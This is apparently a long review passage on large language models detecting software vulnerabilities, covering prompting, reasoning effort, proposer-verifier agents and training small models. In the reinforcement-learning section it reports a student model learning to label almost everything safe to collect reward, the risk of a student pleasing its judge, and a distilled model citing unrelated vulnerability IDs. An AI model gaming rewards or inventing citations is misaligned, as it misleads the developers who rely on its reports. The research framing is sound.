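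Steenhoek and colleagues looked more closely at which steps fail, testing 14 models on SVEN, a hand-checked set of 386 vulnerable functions and their fixes. They used plain questions and ordinary examples, as well as new prompts that included functions before and after a fix, and example reasoning based on vulnerability reports or static analysis output. The new prompts slightly improved the best result for 11 of the 14 models. No model got above 55% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on vulnerable and on fixed functions) with any prompt, which corresponds to a net score of at most 0.1.

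In 43% of the 300 responses examined, the model failed to notice or understand an individual statement, most often a bounds or null-pointer check. Only 9% contained a faulty logical inference, such as a conclusion that contradicted an earlier step. Most of the errors therefore occurred before the model had to combine facts about the code.

Judging this reasoning is difficult for people too. In one example from Steenhoek and colleagues, the code limits two numbers so that each is at most 32,767 after adding one, then multiplies them together and by the size of a pointer. GPT-4 warned that the result could overflow a 32-bit integer. The researchers counted this warning as an arithmetic error, assuming 8-byte pointers. But 32,767 × 32,767 × 8 is about 8.6 billion, twice what a 32-bit integer can hold, and the product they report is the value left after the overflow. Whether the warning was right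 depends on the machine and on how the program's allocation function stores the size, which the function under review doesn't show.

### Tracing data and criticizing the answer

Tamberg and Bahsi (2024), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection*, compared more prompts than any of the earlier studies and published the cost of each. They used 578 files, half vulnerable and half safe, from Juliet, a synthetic Java test set. GPT-4 Turbo had to detect each weakness and name its type. They removed comments and gave files and functions neutral names, because the original comments and names revealed the answers.

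One prompt asked the model to analyze how data flows through the program and what makes it safe along the way. Another set out eight steps modelled on a code review:

1. List possible vulnerabilities.
2. Review how the code handles user input.
3. Analyze data flows.
4. Look for protections.
5. Evaluate conditional branches.
6. Assess error handling.
7. Look for passwords or other secrets in plain text.
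8. Give a verdict.

For self-criticism, they showed the model its own answer, asked it to find problems, and then asked it to improve the answer based on them.

| Method | Flaws found (of 289) | False alarms (of 289) | F1 | Net score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 134 | 131 | 0.484 | 0.01 | $4.38 |
| Plain, and propose a fix | 161 | 168 | 0.521 | −0.02 | $11.86 |
| Data flow | 150 | 102 | 0.555 | 0.17 | $9.33 |
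| Eight steps | 160 | 88 | 0.596 | 0.25 | $13.40 |
| Plain, then self-criticism | 140 | 49 | 0.586 | 0.31 | $17.47 |
| Data flow, then self-criticism | 171 | 57 | 0.662 | 0.39 | $34.58 |
| Eight steps, then self-criticism | 161 | 85 | 0.602 | 0.26 | $45.94 |
| SpotBugs with a security plugin | 152 | 23 | 0.655 | 0.45 | n/a |

Most of these gains came from telling vulnerable files from safe ones more accurately. When the model criticized its own answer to the plain prompt, false alarms fell from 131 to 49 and it found slightly more flaws. But asking for a fix raised F1 only because the model flagged more files.

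The best prompt narrowly beat SpotBugs, a conventional static analysis tool, on F1, but SpotBugs had the higher net score because it raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Adding self-criticism to the eight-step prompt also helped little, although it more than tripled the cost. Tamberg and Bahsi suggest that the eight steps had already given the model most of the useful context.

### Why the reported gains disagree

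These are the results of six comparisons between a simpler prompt and a reasoning prompt, with net scores calculated from the published figures:

| Test | Reported score | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, real C and C++ | accuracy 0.52 → 0.74 | 0.00 → 0.46 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Java | accuracy 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.42 → 0.34 |
| Nong and colleagues, GPT-3.5, synthetic C and C++ | F1 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
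| Nong and colleagues, GPT-3.5, real C and C++ | F1 0.04 → 0.58 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Ding, Fu and colleagues, GPT-4, real C and C++ | pair-correct 0.05 → 0.13 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Tamberg and Bahsi, eight steps, synthetic Java | F1 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.01 → 0.25 |

The choice of metric accounts for a lot of the disagreement. The largest rise in F1, from 0.04 to 0.58, comes with almost no improvement in net score.

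Results also depend on the code. A synthetic test file usually contains everything needed to judge it, so careful reading can help. Nong and colleagues attributed 35% of the vulnerabilities GPT-3.5 missed in real code to missing context, compared with only 8% in synthetic code. But models can still do poorly on simple code. Steenhoek and colleagues also tested functions averaging 25 lines, and balanced accuracy ranged from 42% to 67%.

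The first row is an exception to this pattern, with a large gain on real code. Its baseline was unusually bad because the plain prompt made the model flag almost everything. The test also didn't score matched pairs, so the model could have used differences between functions that had nothing to do with the flaw. The single-prompt version failed, which suggests that the gain may not carry over to other ways of asking for a summary. This result is weak evidence that summaries help in general, but it does show that a prompt can sometimes do more than change the flag rate.

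### Reasoning or security knowledge?

Most reasoning prompts also give the model some information about security. The eight-step prompt, for instance, includes a reminder to look for plain-text secrets, and a worked example explains what a weakness is. A gain from such a prompt could come from the written steps, the added knowledge or both.

Asking a model to criticize its own answer to a plain prompt comes close to testing the effect of reasoning steps alone, because it adds no facts about the code and no list of weaknesses. On Juliet, it raised the net score from 0.01 to 0.31. Tamberg and Bahsi also rewrote their data-flow prompt to ask explicitly for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the net score from 0.17 to 0.24. So reasoning itself appears to help, at least on synthetic code.

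The content of the steps also matters. A prompt built from a generic code-review checklist had a net score of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the eight security-focused steps.

Nong and colleagues ran several controls on their real C and C++ pairs. GPT-3.5's recall was 0.4% when the examples gave only answers, 4.8% when they explained the code line by line, and 2.4% when the prompt described the method without any examples. Examples about different weaknesses gave a recall of 66.3%, almost as high as the 68.7% from examples about the right one, so the improvement did not come from knowledge of the particular weakness. But precision stayed near 50% with both sets of examples, so the model had probably learned to report flaws more often without learning to recognize them.

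Giving the model facts about the code can help, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues used a parser to list the library calls in each function and added the list to the plain prompt. On Java, this raised the net score from 0.42 to 0.53, higher than with their two-step prompt. On C and C++, the net score stayed near zero.

Steenhoek and colleagues went further and supplied the facts that models kept getting wrong. For null-pointer flaws, a static analysis tool marked where each pointer could become null, where the code checked it and where the code used it. The prompt then gave a four-step procedure for reaching a verdict from them. In three models, errors about checks fell by 15% to 70%, but the models still missed 23% to 67% of the checks, and their verdicts hardly improved. Steenhoek and colleagues suspect that the models then failed at a later step, such as working out how variables relate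 to one another. If so, a reviewer also needs to be able to reason from the facts, and these models could not do that well enough.

### Since 2024

*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) repeated the comparison with ten newer open models, on 593 vulnerabilities from large C and C++ projects such as Linux and Mozilla. The plain prompt allowed no explanation, and the chain-of-thought prompt set out six steps of analysis. A third prompt, "Think", asked for reasoning in a marked section, including an attempt to rule out false positives. A fourth, "Think & Verify", added a confidence score and a second check of each finding.

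| Prompt | Correct on vulnerable code | Correct on patched code |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.7% | 34.0% |
| Chain of thought | 44.9% | 54.9% |
| Think | 55.5% | 51.6% |
| Think & Verify | 57.9% | 57.7% |

Something seems to be wrong with the plain-prompt scores. If they were reliable, the improvement on both vulnerable and patched code would look like strong evidence for reasoning, because a model can't improve on both just by flagging more. But Qwen2.5-coder 7B identified only 0.3% of the vulnerable samples, which suggests that it almost always answered "no". It should then have been right about nearly all the patched samples, yet its reported score on them is 49.9%. For nine of the ten models, the score on patched code is within three points of *half* the share of vulnerable samples that the model missed.

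A scoring error that halved these results would explain the pattern. The plain prompt's true average on patched code would then be about 68%, and Think & Verify would have lowered it by 10 points while raising the score on vulnerable code by 21. Overall, that would still be an improvement, but only about a quarter as large as reported. A small test on ten vulnerabilities from 2025 is consistent with this explanation. In that test, Think & Verify raised the score on vulnerable code from 34% to 67.5% and lowered the score on patched code from 61% to 51%.

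Part of Think & Verify's lead over the chain-of-thought prompt also comes from producing fewer unclear answers, which Zibaeirad and Vieira counted as wrong. Models gave no clear verdict on about 20% of samples with chain of thought and 9% with Think & Verify.

Chain-of-thought prompting didn't solve the problem in Wiryadi's 2026 experiments either. But researchers now test more carefully. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for evaluating code models, words each prompt three ways, which helps guard against the kind of effect that "buggy" and "correct" had on ChatGPT. *QuiLL* (2025) uses step-by-step prompts and criticizes earlier evaluations for relying on known vulnerabilities, synthetic data and hand-picked context.

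Comparisons of prompts also matter less now that researchers can vary a model's reasoning effort instead. *SecCodePRM* (2026) did this with the open model GPT-oss-120B, which looked for vulnerabilities in partial code. Its recall rose from 51% at low effort to 71% at high effort, while its precision stayed at around 15%.

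## Reasoning models and how long they think

Users can prompt any model to reason, but developers train reasoning models to do it at length, so these models might make better use of the extra steps. In 2025, researchers began comparing them with ordinary models on vulnerability detection. In most of these comparisons, the models also differ in size and training data, but in 2026 several groups avoided that problem by changing only the effort setting of a single model.

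### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, put the same plain question to two reasoning models and five ordinary ones. The test set had 2,026 functions in seven programming languages, about half of them vulnerable. These are the results for six of the models, with net scores (recall minus the false-alarm rate) calculated from the published figures:

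| Model | Type | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-plus | reasoning | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | ordinary | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Code Llama | ordinary | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | ordinary | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.04 |

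(The published error rates for the seventh model, GPT-4o, contradict each other, but its accuracy was 49.9%, which is also chance.)

The reasoning models did best, but they barely beat guessing. With this many functions, the margin of error on a net score is about 0.04 either way, so even DeepSeek-R1's lead over guessing is borderline. Fine-tuning helped far more, with GPT-4o reaching 72% accuracy after training on labelled functions and seeing a few examples in the prompt.

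Shu and colleagues also asked the models to point out the vulnerable lines in functions known to be vulnerable. The reasoning models had F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.31, below GPT-4o's 0.33. Their precision was higher, at 0.33 to 0.37 compared with at most 0.27 for the ordinary models, but they found fewer of the vulnerable lines than GPT-4o did.

The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models was much wider in *Advancing Software Vulnerability Detection with Reasoning LLMs* (2025). It used C and C++ files from SARD, the partly synthetic collection that Zhang and colleagues used for their Java test. DeepSeek-R1 was 95.1% accurate and OpenAI's o3-mini 93.4%, compared with roughly 89% for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. About seven in ten files were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every file would have been about 70% accurate.

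The prompt asked every model to analyse the code step by step, so the ordinary models also reasoned in writing. The experiment therefore compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 had an AUROC of 0.964 and V3 had 0.914, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. R1 wrote about twice as much text, and the whole test cost $9.38 with R1 and $2.85 with V3.

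The gain looks smaller when scores are averaged over types of weakness instead of files, with R1 at 86.9% and GPT-4o-mini at 84.9%. R1 did especially badly on path traversal, a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. One short program read a file name from the user and opened the file without any check, yet both R1 and o3-mini gave the program a 0% probability of being vulnerable. R1's reasoning covered the program's arguments, buffer overflows and string formatting, but not which files a user might name.

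*SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on memory errors in real code. It used 1,078 samples, half of them patched, plus altered copies that brought the total to about 16,000. DeepSeek-R1 got 52.0% right with a plain question, while Llama 3.1 405B got 45.1% with "Let's think step by step". DeepSeek-R1 therefore scored about seven points higher than Llama, but only two points above the 50% expected from guessing.

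Differences in model size also complicate this comparison. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Wang and colleagues classify as reasoning before it answers, did better than the much larger Llama model but worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they believe is larger than Flash and does not reason this way. Studies also categorize models differently. Wang and colleagues count GPT-4o among the models with built-in chain of thought, while Shu and colleagues use it as an example of a model without it.

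### One agent proposes, another verifies

In November 2026, Pinzger and colleagues published SBVUL, a system that offers a better test because they ran the same models at several levels of effort. It divides the work between two *agents*, which are models that work in a loop with tools. Here, the tools let them read files and search the project.

The first agent receives a function and looks for statements that an attacker could exploit. It can follow calls into and out of the function. It then lists candidates, each with a line number and a reason. For `store_name`, a good candidate would be the `memcpy` line, with the reason that nothing limits `n`.

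The second agent sees only the first one's list, not its reasoning. It investigates each candidate, then confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. To confirm the `memcpy` candidate, it has to trace where `n` comes from and explain how an attacker could influence its value. SBVUL classifies a function as vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one candidate.

Pinzger and colleagues ran the system on 200 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul, chosen at random with at most ten from any project. To locate the flaws, they gave Opus 5.5 the public description of each vulnerability and its fix, then had two people check every answer. This produced a list of 380 exploitable statements. The reviewers changed the list for only six functions, so it might still be biased towards statements that Opus would label exploitable.

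The main measure is the *hit rate*. For the first agent, this is the share of vulnerable functions in which at least one candidate is a truly exploitable statement:

| Model | Pairs | Effort | Hit rate | Cost of the extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 200 | none → medium | 56% → 55% | 3.9 times the runtime |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49 | none → high | 59% → 73% | not reported |
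| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49 | high → max | 73% → 78% | 2.6 times the tokens |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 49 | medium → xhigh | 67% → 78% | 4.7 times the price |
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | medium → xhigh | 80% → 97% | 4.7 times the runtime |

Three of the four models found more flaws with more effort, but the sample was only 49 functions. DeepSeek's rise from 73% to 78% is two functions, and Sonnet's 11-point rise is five or six. Pinzger and colleagues ran each configuration once and warn that differences of a few points could be noise. The 14-point gain from switching on DeepSeek's thinking and the gain for Opus are harder to dismiss as noise.

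Switching thinking on also raised DeepSeek's precision, the share of its candidates that were right. Counting every candidate in a patched function as wrong, about one in 20 was right without thinking and one in eight at high effort. At maximum effort this fell to one in ten, so the last few flaws it found came with more wrong candidates. Sonnet's precision did not fall this way, rising from 7.1% to 11.0%.

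Qwen is the exception, but its test may not have been entirely fair. Pinzger and colleagues capped its thinking at 4,096 tokens, and 26 of its runs at medium effort included a call that timed out and succeeded only when they repeated it without thinking. Those 26 runs can't explain much of the flat result across 400 functions, but a higher cap might have changed the result.

The choice of reviewer model mattered at least as much as its effort setting. On the same 49 pairs, Opus at medium effort had nearly the same hit rate as Sonnet at xhigh effort (76% versus 78%), with better precision and at 41% of the cost.

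### More effort in the verifier

The second agent has to reach a verdict, so its task is closer to what a reviewer does in practice. Pinzger and colleagues ran Opus as this verifier on all 200 pairs at two levels of effort. Both runs started from the same candidates, which Opus had proposed at medium effort, so any difference comes from the verification. A hit now requires a confirmed candidate on an exploitable statement, with an explanation that another model accepts.

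| Result | Medium | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 66% (131) | 73% (146) |
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 89% (177) | 94% (187) |
| Patched functions flagged | 52% (104) | 54% (108) |
| Correct pairs | 39% (78) | 42% (84) |
| Both flagged | 99 | 103 |
| Both cleared | 18 | 8 |
| Reversed pairs | 5 | 5 |
| Net score | 0.365 | 0.395 |
| Time per function | 33 s | 121 s |

With more effort, Opus confirmed a true flaw in 15 more functions. That was most of the possible gain, because the candidate list contained an exploitable statement in only 153 functions. But it also flagged four more patched functions, and pair-correct rose by only three percentage points. Opus cleared both versions in ten fewer pairs, with a net increase of six correct pairs and four pairs in which it flagged both versions.

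Running Opus at xhigh effort cost 3.5 times as much as at medium. It also made about 14 tool calls per function at xhigh and five at medium, so some of the improvement may come from reading more of the project rather than from thinking longer.

Most of the gain came from out-of-bounds reads and writes, the type of flaw in `store_name`. The hit rate on these 75 functions rose from 69% to 84%, which accounts for about 11 of the 15 extra finds. On the seven functions with access-control or authentication flaws, hits fell from six to five. These samples are small, but the pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps most when a reviewer has to follow a value through several steps.

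The other models gained less consistently:

- DeepSeek did no better at maximum effort than at high effort on 30 pairs, and took three times as long.
- Sonnet went from 22 hits to 36 on 49 pairs when both agents worked at xhigh. Opus also got 36 at medium effort, for a third of the price.
- Qwen got 51 hits without thinking and 52 with it. Its precision on the vulnerable functions did improve, from 0.32 to 0.43, because it confirmed fewer wrong candidates.

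Pinzger and colleagues estimate that, at the full PrimeVul dataset's base rate of 3%, a developer would have to inspect about 20 functions flagged by Opus at xhigh to find one that was really vulnerable. The figure is 25 if the confirmed statement also has to be the right one.

The same calculation for medium effort gives nearly identical precision. In a project of 10,000 functions, 300 of them vulnerable, moving from medium to xhigh would catch about 15 more vulnerable functions and add about 190 false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a team that must not miss anything, although the estimate of extra false alarms rests on a difference of only four functions.

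### Building an input that reaches the flaw

Proving that `store_name` is vulnerable means finding an input that makes `n` larger than 64. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures a closely related skill. An agent receives the source code of a real C or C++ program and has to write an input that makes the program take a given branch, meaning a path that it takes only if some condition holds. Automated testing had already found such an input for every task, so a solution always exists, and running the program shows whether the agent's input works.

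There are 60 tasks from 16 programs, and each comes in two versions. In one, the agent has to work from the source code without learning whether its attempts are getting closer. In the other, it can submit attempts to a checker that reports its progress. Shi and colleagues ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 on both versions at three levels of effort:

| Effort | Solved with feedback | Solved without feedback |
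|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 60 (25.0%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |
| Medium | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |
| High | 23 of 60 (38.3%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

High effort solved the most tasks in both versions, while low and medium effort solved about the same number. Each task was run only once per setting, so a gain of seven or eight tasks in 60 could be partly luck. A separate run at the model's default effort solved 14 tasks with feedback and one without, fewer than any of the three runs in the table.

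The extra thinking helped the agent satisfy the branch's condition once it had reached the function containing the branch. With feedback, the agent reached that function in 47 tasks at low effort and 46 at high effort, but it then satisfied the condition in 15 cases at low effort and 23 at high effort. Working out what input satisfies a condition is a multi-step problem, like predicting a variable's value, the task on which Chen and colleagues found such large gains from reasoning.

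Feedback helped even more than effort did. GLM-5.1 solved more tasks at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it. With feedback, an agent can test its guesses, so it doesn't have to get everything right by reasoning alone.

But every branch in SWE-Test is reachable, so the agent, unlike a reviewer of the patched `store_name`, never has to conclude that no suitable input exists.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

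More thinking can also lead a model away from a correct answer, which researchers call *overthinking*. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When More Thinking Hurts*, using two small reasoning models on mathematics and science. They controlled the length of the reasoning, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reached the limit, they made it answer.

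The better model's accuracy on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then dipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a difference of less than one problem. Its accuracy on 198 difficult science questions fell more clearly, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

The best length of reasoning depended on the difficulty of the problem. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest. Thinking longer about an easy problem gives the model little to improve and many chances to make a mistake.

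In one example, the model had correctly counted 220 possibilities after 4,000 tokens. It then double-checked, suspected it had counted some cases twice, and changed its answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer had turned wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In another 16, it tried a second valid method and made a mistake.

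These cases explain the mechanism better than the study's statistics do. Zhou and colleagues' counts of answers that changed from right to wrong don't match their description of how they counted. They say the count for each length includes every change from that point onwards, so the total should shrink as the starting point moves later, but it grows from 31 to 83. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished is also artificial, and may make it behave oddly. Still, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) had reported a similar rise and fall on three mathematics benchmarks.

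Thinking does not always help newer models either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on manipulating individual characters in text, with thinking switched on and off. Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one worked example. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on tasks where its scores were already nearly perfect.

None of this shows that reviewers overthink code. In SBVUL, no model's hit rate fell by more than a point with more effort. This is probably because a mathematics problem has one answer, so a new answer replaces the old one, while a search for flaws produces a list. If a reviewer has already listed an unchecked `memcpy`, a later bad idea only adds to the list.

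For safe code, though, one mistaken suspicion is enough to cause a false alarm. A reviewer clears a function only if it rejects every suspicion it raises, and a reviewer that thinks for longer may raise more of them. In the patched `store_name`, for example, the reviewer could accept the new check but still flag the function over the length of `src`.

### Finding flaws and clearing safe code

Something like this seems to have happened in SBVUL. Opus proposed almost five candidates per patched function, slightly more than per vulnerable one. When it acted as the verifier, raising its effort from medium to xhigh increased the share of candidates it confirmed from 28% to 29% in patched functions and from 50% to 52% in vulnerable ones. More effort mostly led it to confirm a few more of both kinds, although its task was also to rule candidates out.

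Pinzger and colleagues conclude that models often fail to recognize that a patch has removed the vulnerability. Their data suggest a somewhat different explanation, that models flag patched functions for something other than the flaw the patch fixed. They also scored the pairs by a more lenient rule, which counts flagging a patched function as a mistake only if the explanation describes the fixed flaw. By that rule, Opus got 67.5% of pairs right at medium effort and 75.5% at xhigh.

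Opus flagged 104 patched functions at medium effort, but the published scores for this rule imply that it flagged only 16 of them for the old flaw. At xhigh effort, it was 18 or 19 of 108. In most cases, then, Opus reported a different flaw from the one that had been patched. Some of these reports may be correct, since a patched function can contain other vulnerabilities and nobody checked for them. The model that judged Opus's explanations also didn't see the code. Either way, more effort did not reduce how often Opus flagged patched functions.

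Results outside SBVUL are similar. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched for bugs of all kinds in real projects, and the benchmark compared their reports with bugs from the projects' history. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from low to high effort increased its recall from 11.4% to 20.8% and its cost from $276 to $1,185. Across models, recall depended mostly on how many findings an agent reported (correlation 0.94), and no run had a precision above 8.1%. The benchmark counts real bugs missing from its reference list as errors, so the true precision is probably higher.

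*PROBE* also complicates the advice to pay for a stronger model before paying for more effort. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model than Sol, had higher recall and precision at xhigh than Sol had at medium, and the runs cost less. SBVUL's comparison of Sonnet and Opus had the opposite result, so buyers would have to test the models they are considering.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) studied patches that seem right but are wrong. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 patches at three levels of effort, and all three accepted fewer of the wrong ones at high effort than at low. For Opus, medium effort was about as good as high, within a margin of 15 percentage points. The two smaller models needed the higher setting. This is again a gain in catching errors, which a reviewer could achieve partly by being stricter with all patches, including correct ones.

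Across models, too, being good at finding flaws doesn't always mean being good at recognizing safe code. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models whole projects from before and after a security fix. Some of the models that were good at locating the vulnerable files still reported files as vulnerable in the fixed version.

The best evidence that reasoning helps models reject false suspicions comes from models that went from no thinking to some. Thinking made DeepSeek's candidates more than twice as likely to be right and cut Qwen's wrong confirmations in vulnerable functions by about a third. More thinking beyond that has mainly improved the search for flaws. At the highest settings, a reviewer is less likely to miss an overflow like the one in `store_name`, but no more likely to clear the patched version.

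## Training a model to reason about vulnerabilities

Models often flag patched code as vulnerable, and raising their effort setting did not fix this. Further training might, because it can change how a model reasons instead of only giving it more time. Several groups have trained small models for this purpose, which are cheap to run and let a company check its code without sending it to an outside provider. The published results range from large gains to none, and much of the disagreement comes from how each group wrote its training data and what it counted as safe code.

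### From a bug fix to a training example

A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Collect functions from before and after security fixes, often with some unrelated safe functions.
2. Have a stronger "teacher" model write out its reasoning about each function.
3. Throw away the bad reasoning.
4. Fine-tune a smaller "student" model to reproduce the reasoning that is left.
5. Apply reinforcement learning to the student.

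Developers can do the second step in two ways. In *rejection sampling*, they give the teacher only the code, have it make several attempts, and keep the correct ones. In *rationalization*, they also give it the answer. For `store_name`, they would tell the teacher that the function has an out-of-bounds write, show it the fix, and ask for an explanation. This produces an explanation for every function, including those that rejection sampling loses because the teacher never gets them right.

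*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) compared rejection sampling with rationalization on about 19,500 samples of C and C++ code, half vulnerable and half patched. Each sample came with related code, such as type definitions and the functions it calls. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and the student was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The student got three times as many pairs right after rejection sampling as after rationalization.

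Training on the rationalized explanations had led the student model to make things up. It cited catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities that had nothing to do with the code. This makes sense because a teacher model that is given the answer writes things nobody could work out from the code, and the student learns to do the same. When Li and colleagues deleted the rationalized reasoning and trained on the final answers alone, the pair score rose by 37%.

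Nie and colleagues used rejection sampling to train VulnLLM-R, a model with seven billion parameters. They had two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analyze each function eight times each, and kept the shortest reasoning that led to the right answer. When every attempt failed, they gave the teachers advice on that type of weakness and had them try again. For out-of-bounds writes, the advice was to look closely at calculations of buffer sizes and offsets. This produced about 30% more usable examples. They left the advice out of VulnLLM-R's training data. They then trained the model again on summaries of the same reasoning, which is why its answers average only 362 tokens.

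VulnLLM-R had an F1 of 0.72 on Python, 0.74 on C and 0.87 on Java, a language absent from its training data. Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.60 for C and C++. The model scored higher than both of its teacher models, and higher than OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using more computation at test time, by taking a majority vote over up to 16 answers, brought no consistent gain, and cutting the reasoning short sometimes improved the result.

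### Learning from misleading explanations

A student model trained only on good explanations may not learn to recognize bad ones. *R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore had the teacher write two explanations of each function, one arguing for the true label and one for the opposite label. To argue that the unpatched `store_name` is safe, the teacher might write that 64 bytes is plenty for a name.

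Training then pushes the student to find the sound explanation more probable than the misleading one. If *p* is the probability that the student gives to an explanation, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the odds of the sound explanation divided by the odds of the misleading one. The student pays a penalty of:

penalty = −ln(*r* / (1 + *r*))

When the two explanations are equally likely, *r* is 1 and the penalty is 0.69. When the sound explanation has nine times the odds of the other, the penalty falls to 0.11. Weyssow and colleagues added 0.3 times this penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning objective. They call the method reinforcement learning, but the student model learns from a fixed set of explanations and never from answers it generates itself.

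The data covered more than 18,000 functions in C, C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and one of the students had just 1.5 billion. These are the student's results over all five languages, calculated from the published precision and recall:

| How the student was trained | Recall | False-alarm rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give a label, with no reasoning | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
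| On sound explanations only | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| On sound and misleading explanations (R2Vul) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

When trained only on sound explanations, the student did slightly worse than a plain classifier. It did better than the classifier only when training also included the misleading explanations. On C, which had by far the most test functions, even R2Vul performed about the same as the classifier, scoring about 0.51 to the classifier's 0.49.

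The other baselines were weak. The teacher, with a chain-of-thought prompt, had an F1 of 53% on C, compared with 77% for the student. Two static analysis tools, Semgrep and SonarQube, found at most 2% of the vulnerable Java functions.

R2Vul's scores also depend heavily on the proportion of functions that are vulnerable. On Java, its F1 was 85% when half were vulnerable and 39% when one in eleven was. The 39% was still higher than the scores of the two alternatives in the table, which were 35% and 33%.

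### What to reward

In reinforcement learning proper, the student writes its own answers, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve a reward. Li and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which the student answers the same question several times and training compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer to a question gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from that question.

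Suppose the student writes four answers about the unpatched `store_name`. Li and colleagues tested four kinds of reward, which would score them like this:

| Answer | Right label | Right type | Right cause | Detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing limits `n`, so `memcpy` can overflow `buf` | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| There is a buffer overflow inside `save` | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| `save` uses memory after the program has freed it | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
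| The function is safe | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The rubric gives 40% of the weight to the type of weakness, 20% to the location and 40% to the explanation.

Rewarding the right label gives the first three answers the same advantage, +0.58, although two of them describe flaws that don't exist. Rewarding the right cause gives the first answer an advantage of +1.73 and makes the other three less likely.

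Lucky guesses like these are common. Li and colleagues checked 400 answers that the untrained Qwen3-4B gave about vulnerable code. The model called the code vulnerable in 138 answers, but by their figures only about 15 identified the true cause. Rewarding correct labels would have reinforced the other roughly 123 as well. In their experiment, the student performed worse after training on the label reward than before.

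Rewarding the student for naming the right type of weakness worked even worse, because it learned to call nearly everything safe. That answer is easier than naming the type, and it is correct for every patched function. Nie and colleagues had the same problem with a reward that combined label and type. Their model missed far more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, so they left that step out of VulnLLM-R.

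Rewarding the cause worked better, but it requires a judge, another model that compares the student's answer with the official description of the vulnerability and its fix. On the same kind of sample, GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of 400 answers. Most of these named a plausible type of weakness but got the cause wrong, which is the error this reward is supposed to catch. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, made one mistake in 400, and Li and colleagues used it for training. The student might still learn to write wrong answers that its particular judge accepts, so they had a different model grade the final results, and the pair score changed only from 21.1% to 20.9%.

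The next table follows the student through training, using the detailed rubric for the last stage. The recall, false-alarm rate and net score are calculated from the published pair outcomes:

| Model | Correct pairs | Recall | False-alarm rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.5% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| After fine-tuning | 15.0% | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| After reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
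| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 21.6% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Recall is low here because the student has to name the true cause. The false-alarm rate is understated because it counts only reports of the flaw that the patch had fixed, not any other flaws the student claims to see.

The student model caught up with its teacher despite its small size, but it still missed three quarters of the vulnerabilities, and reinforcement learning nearly doubled its false alarms. Fine-tuning improved the net score more than reinforcement learning did, with far less compute. The reinforcement learning runs took about 384 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 16 for all the other training.

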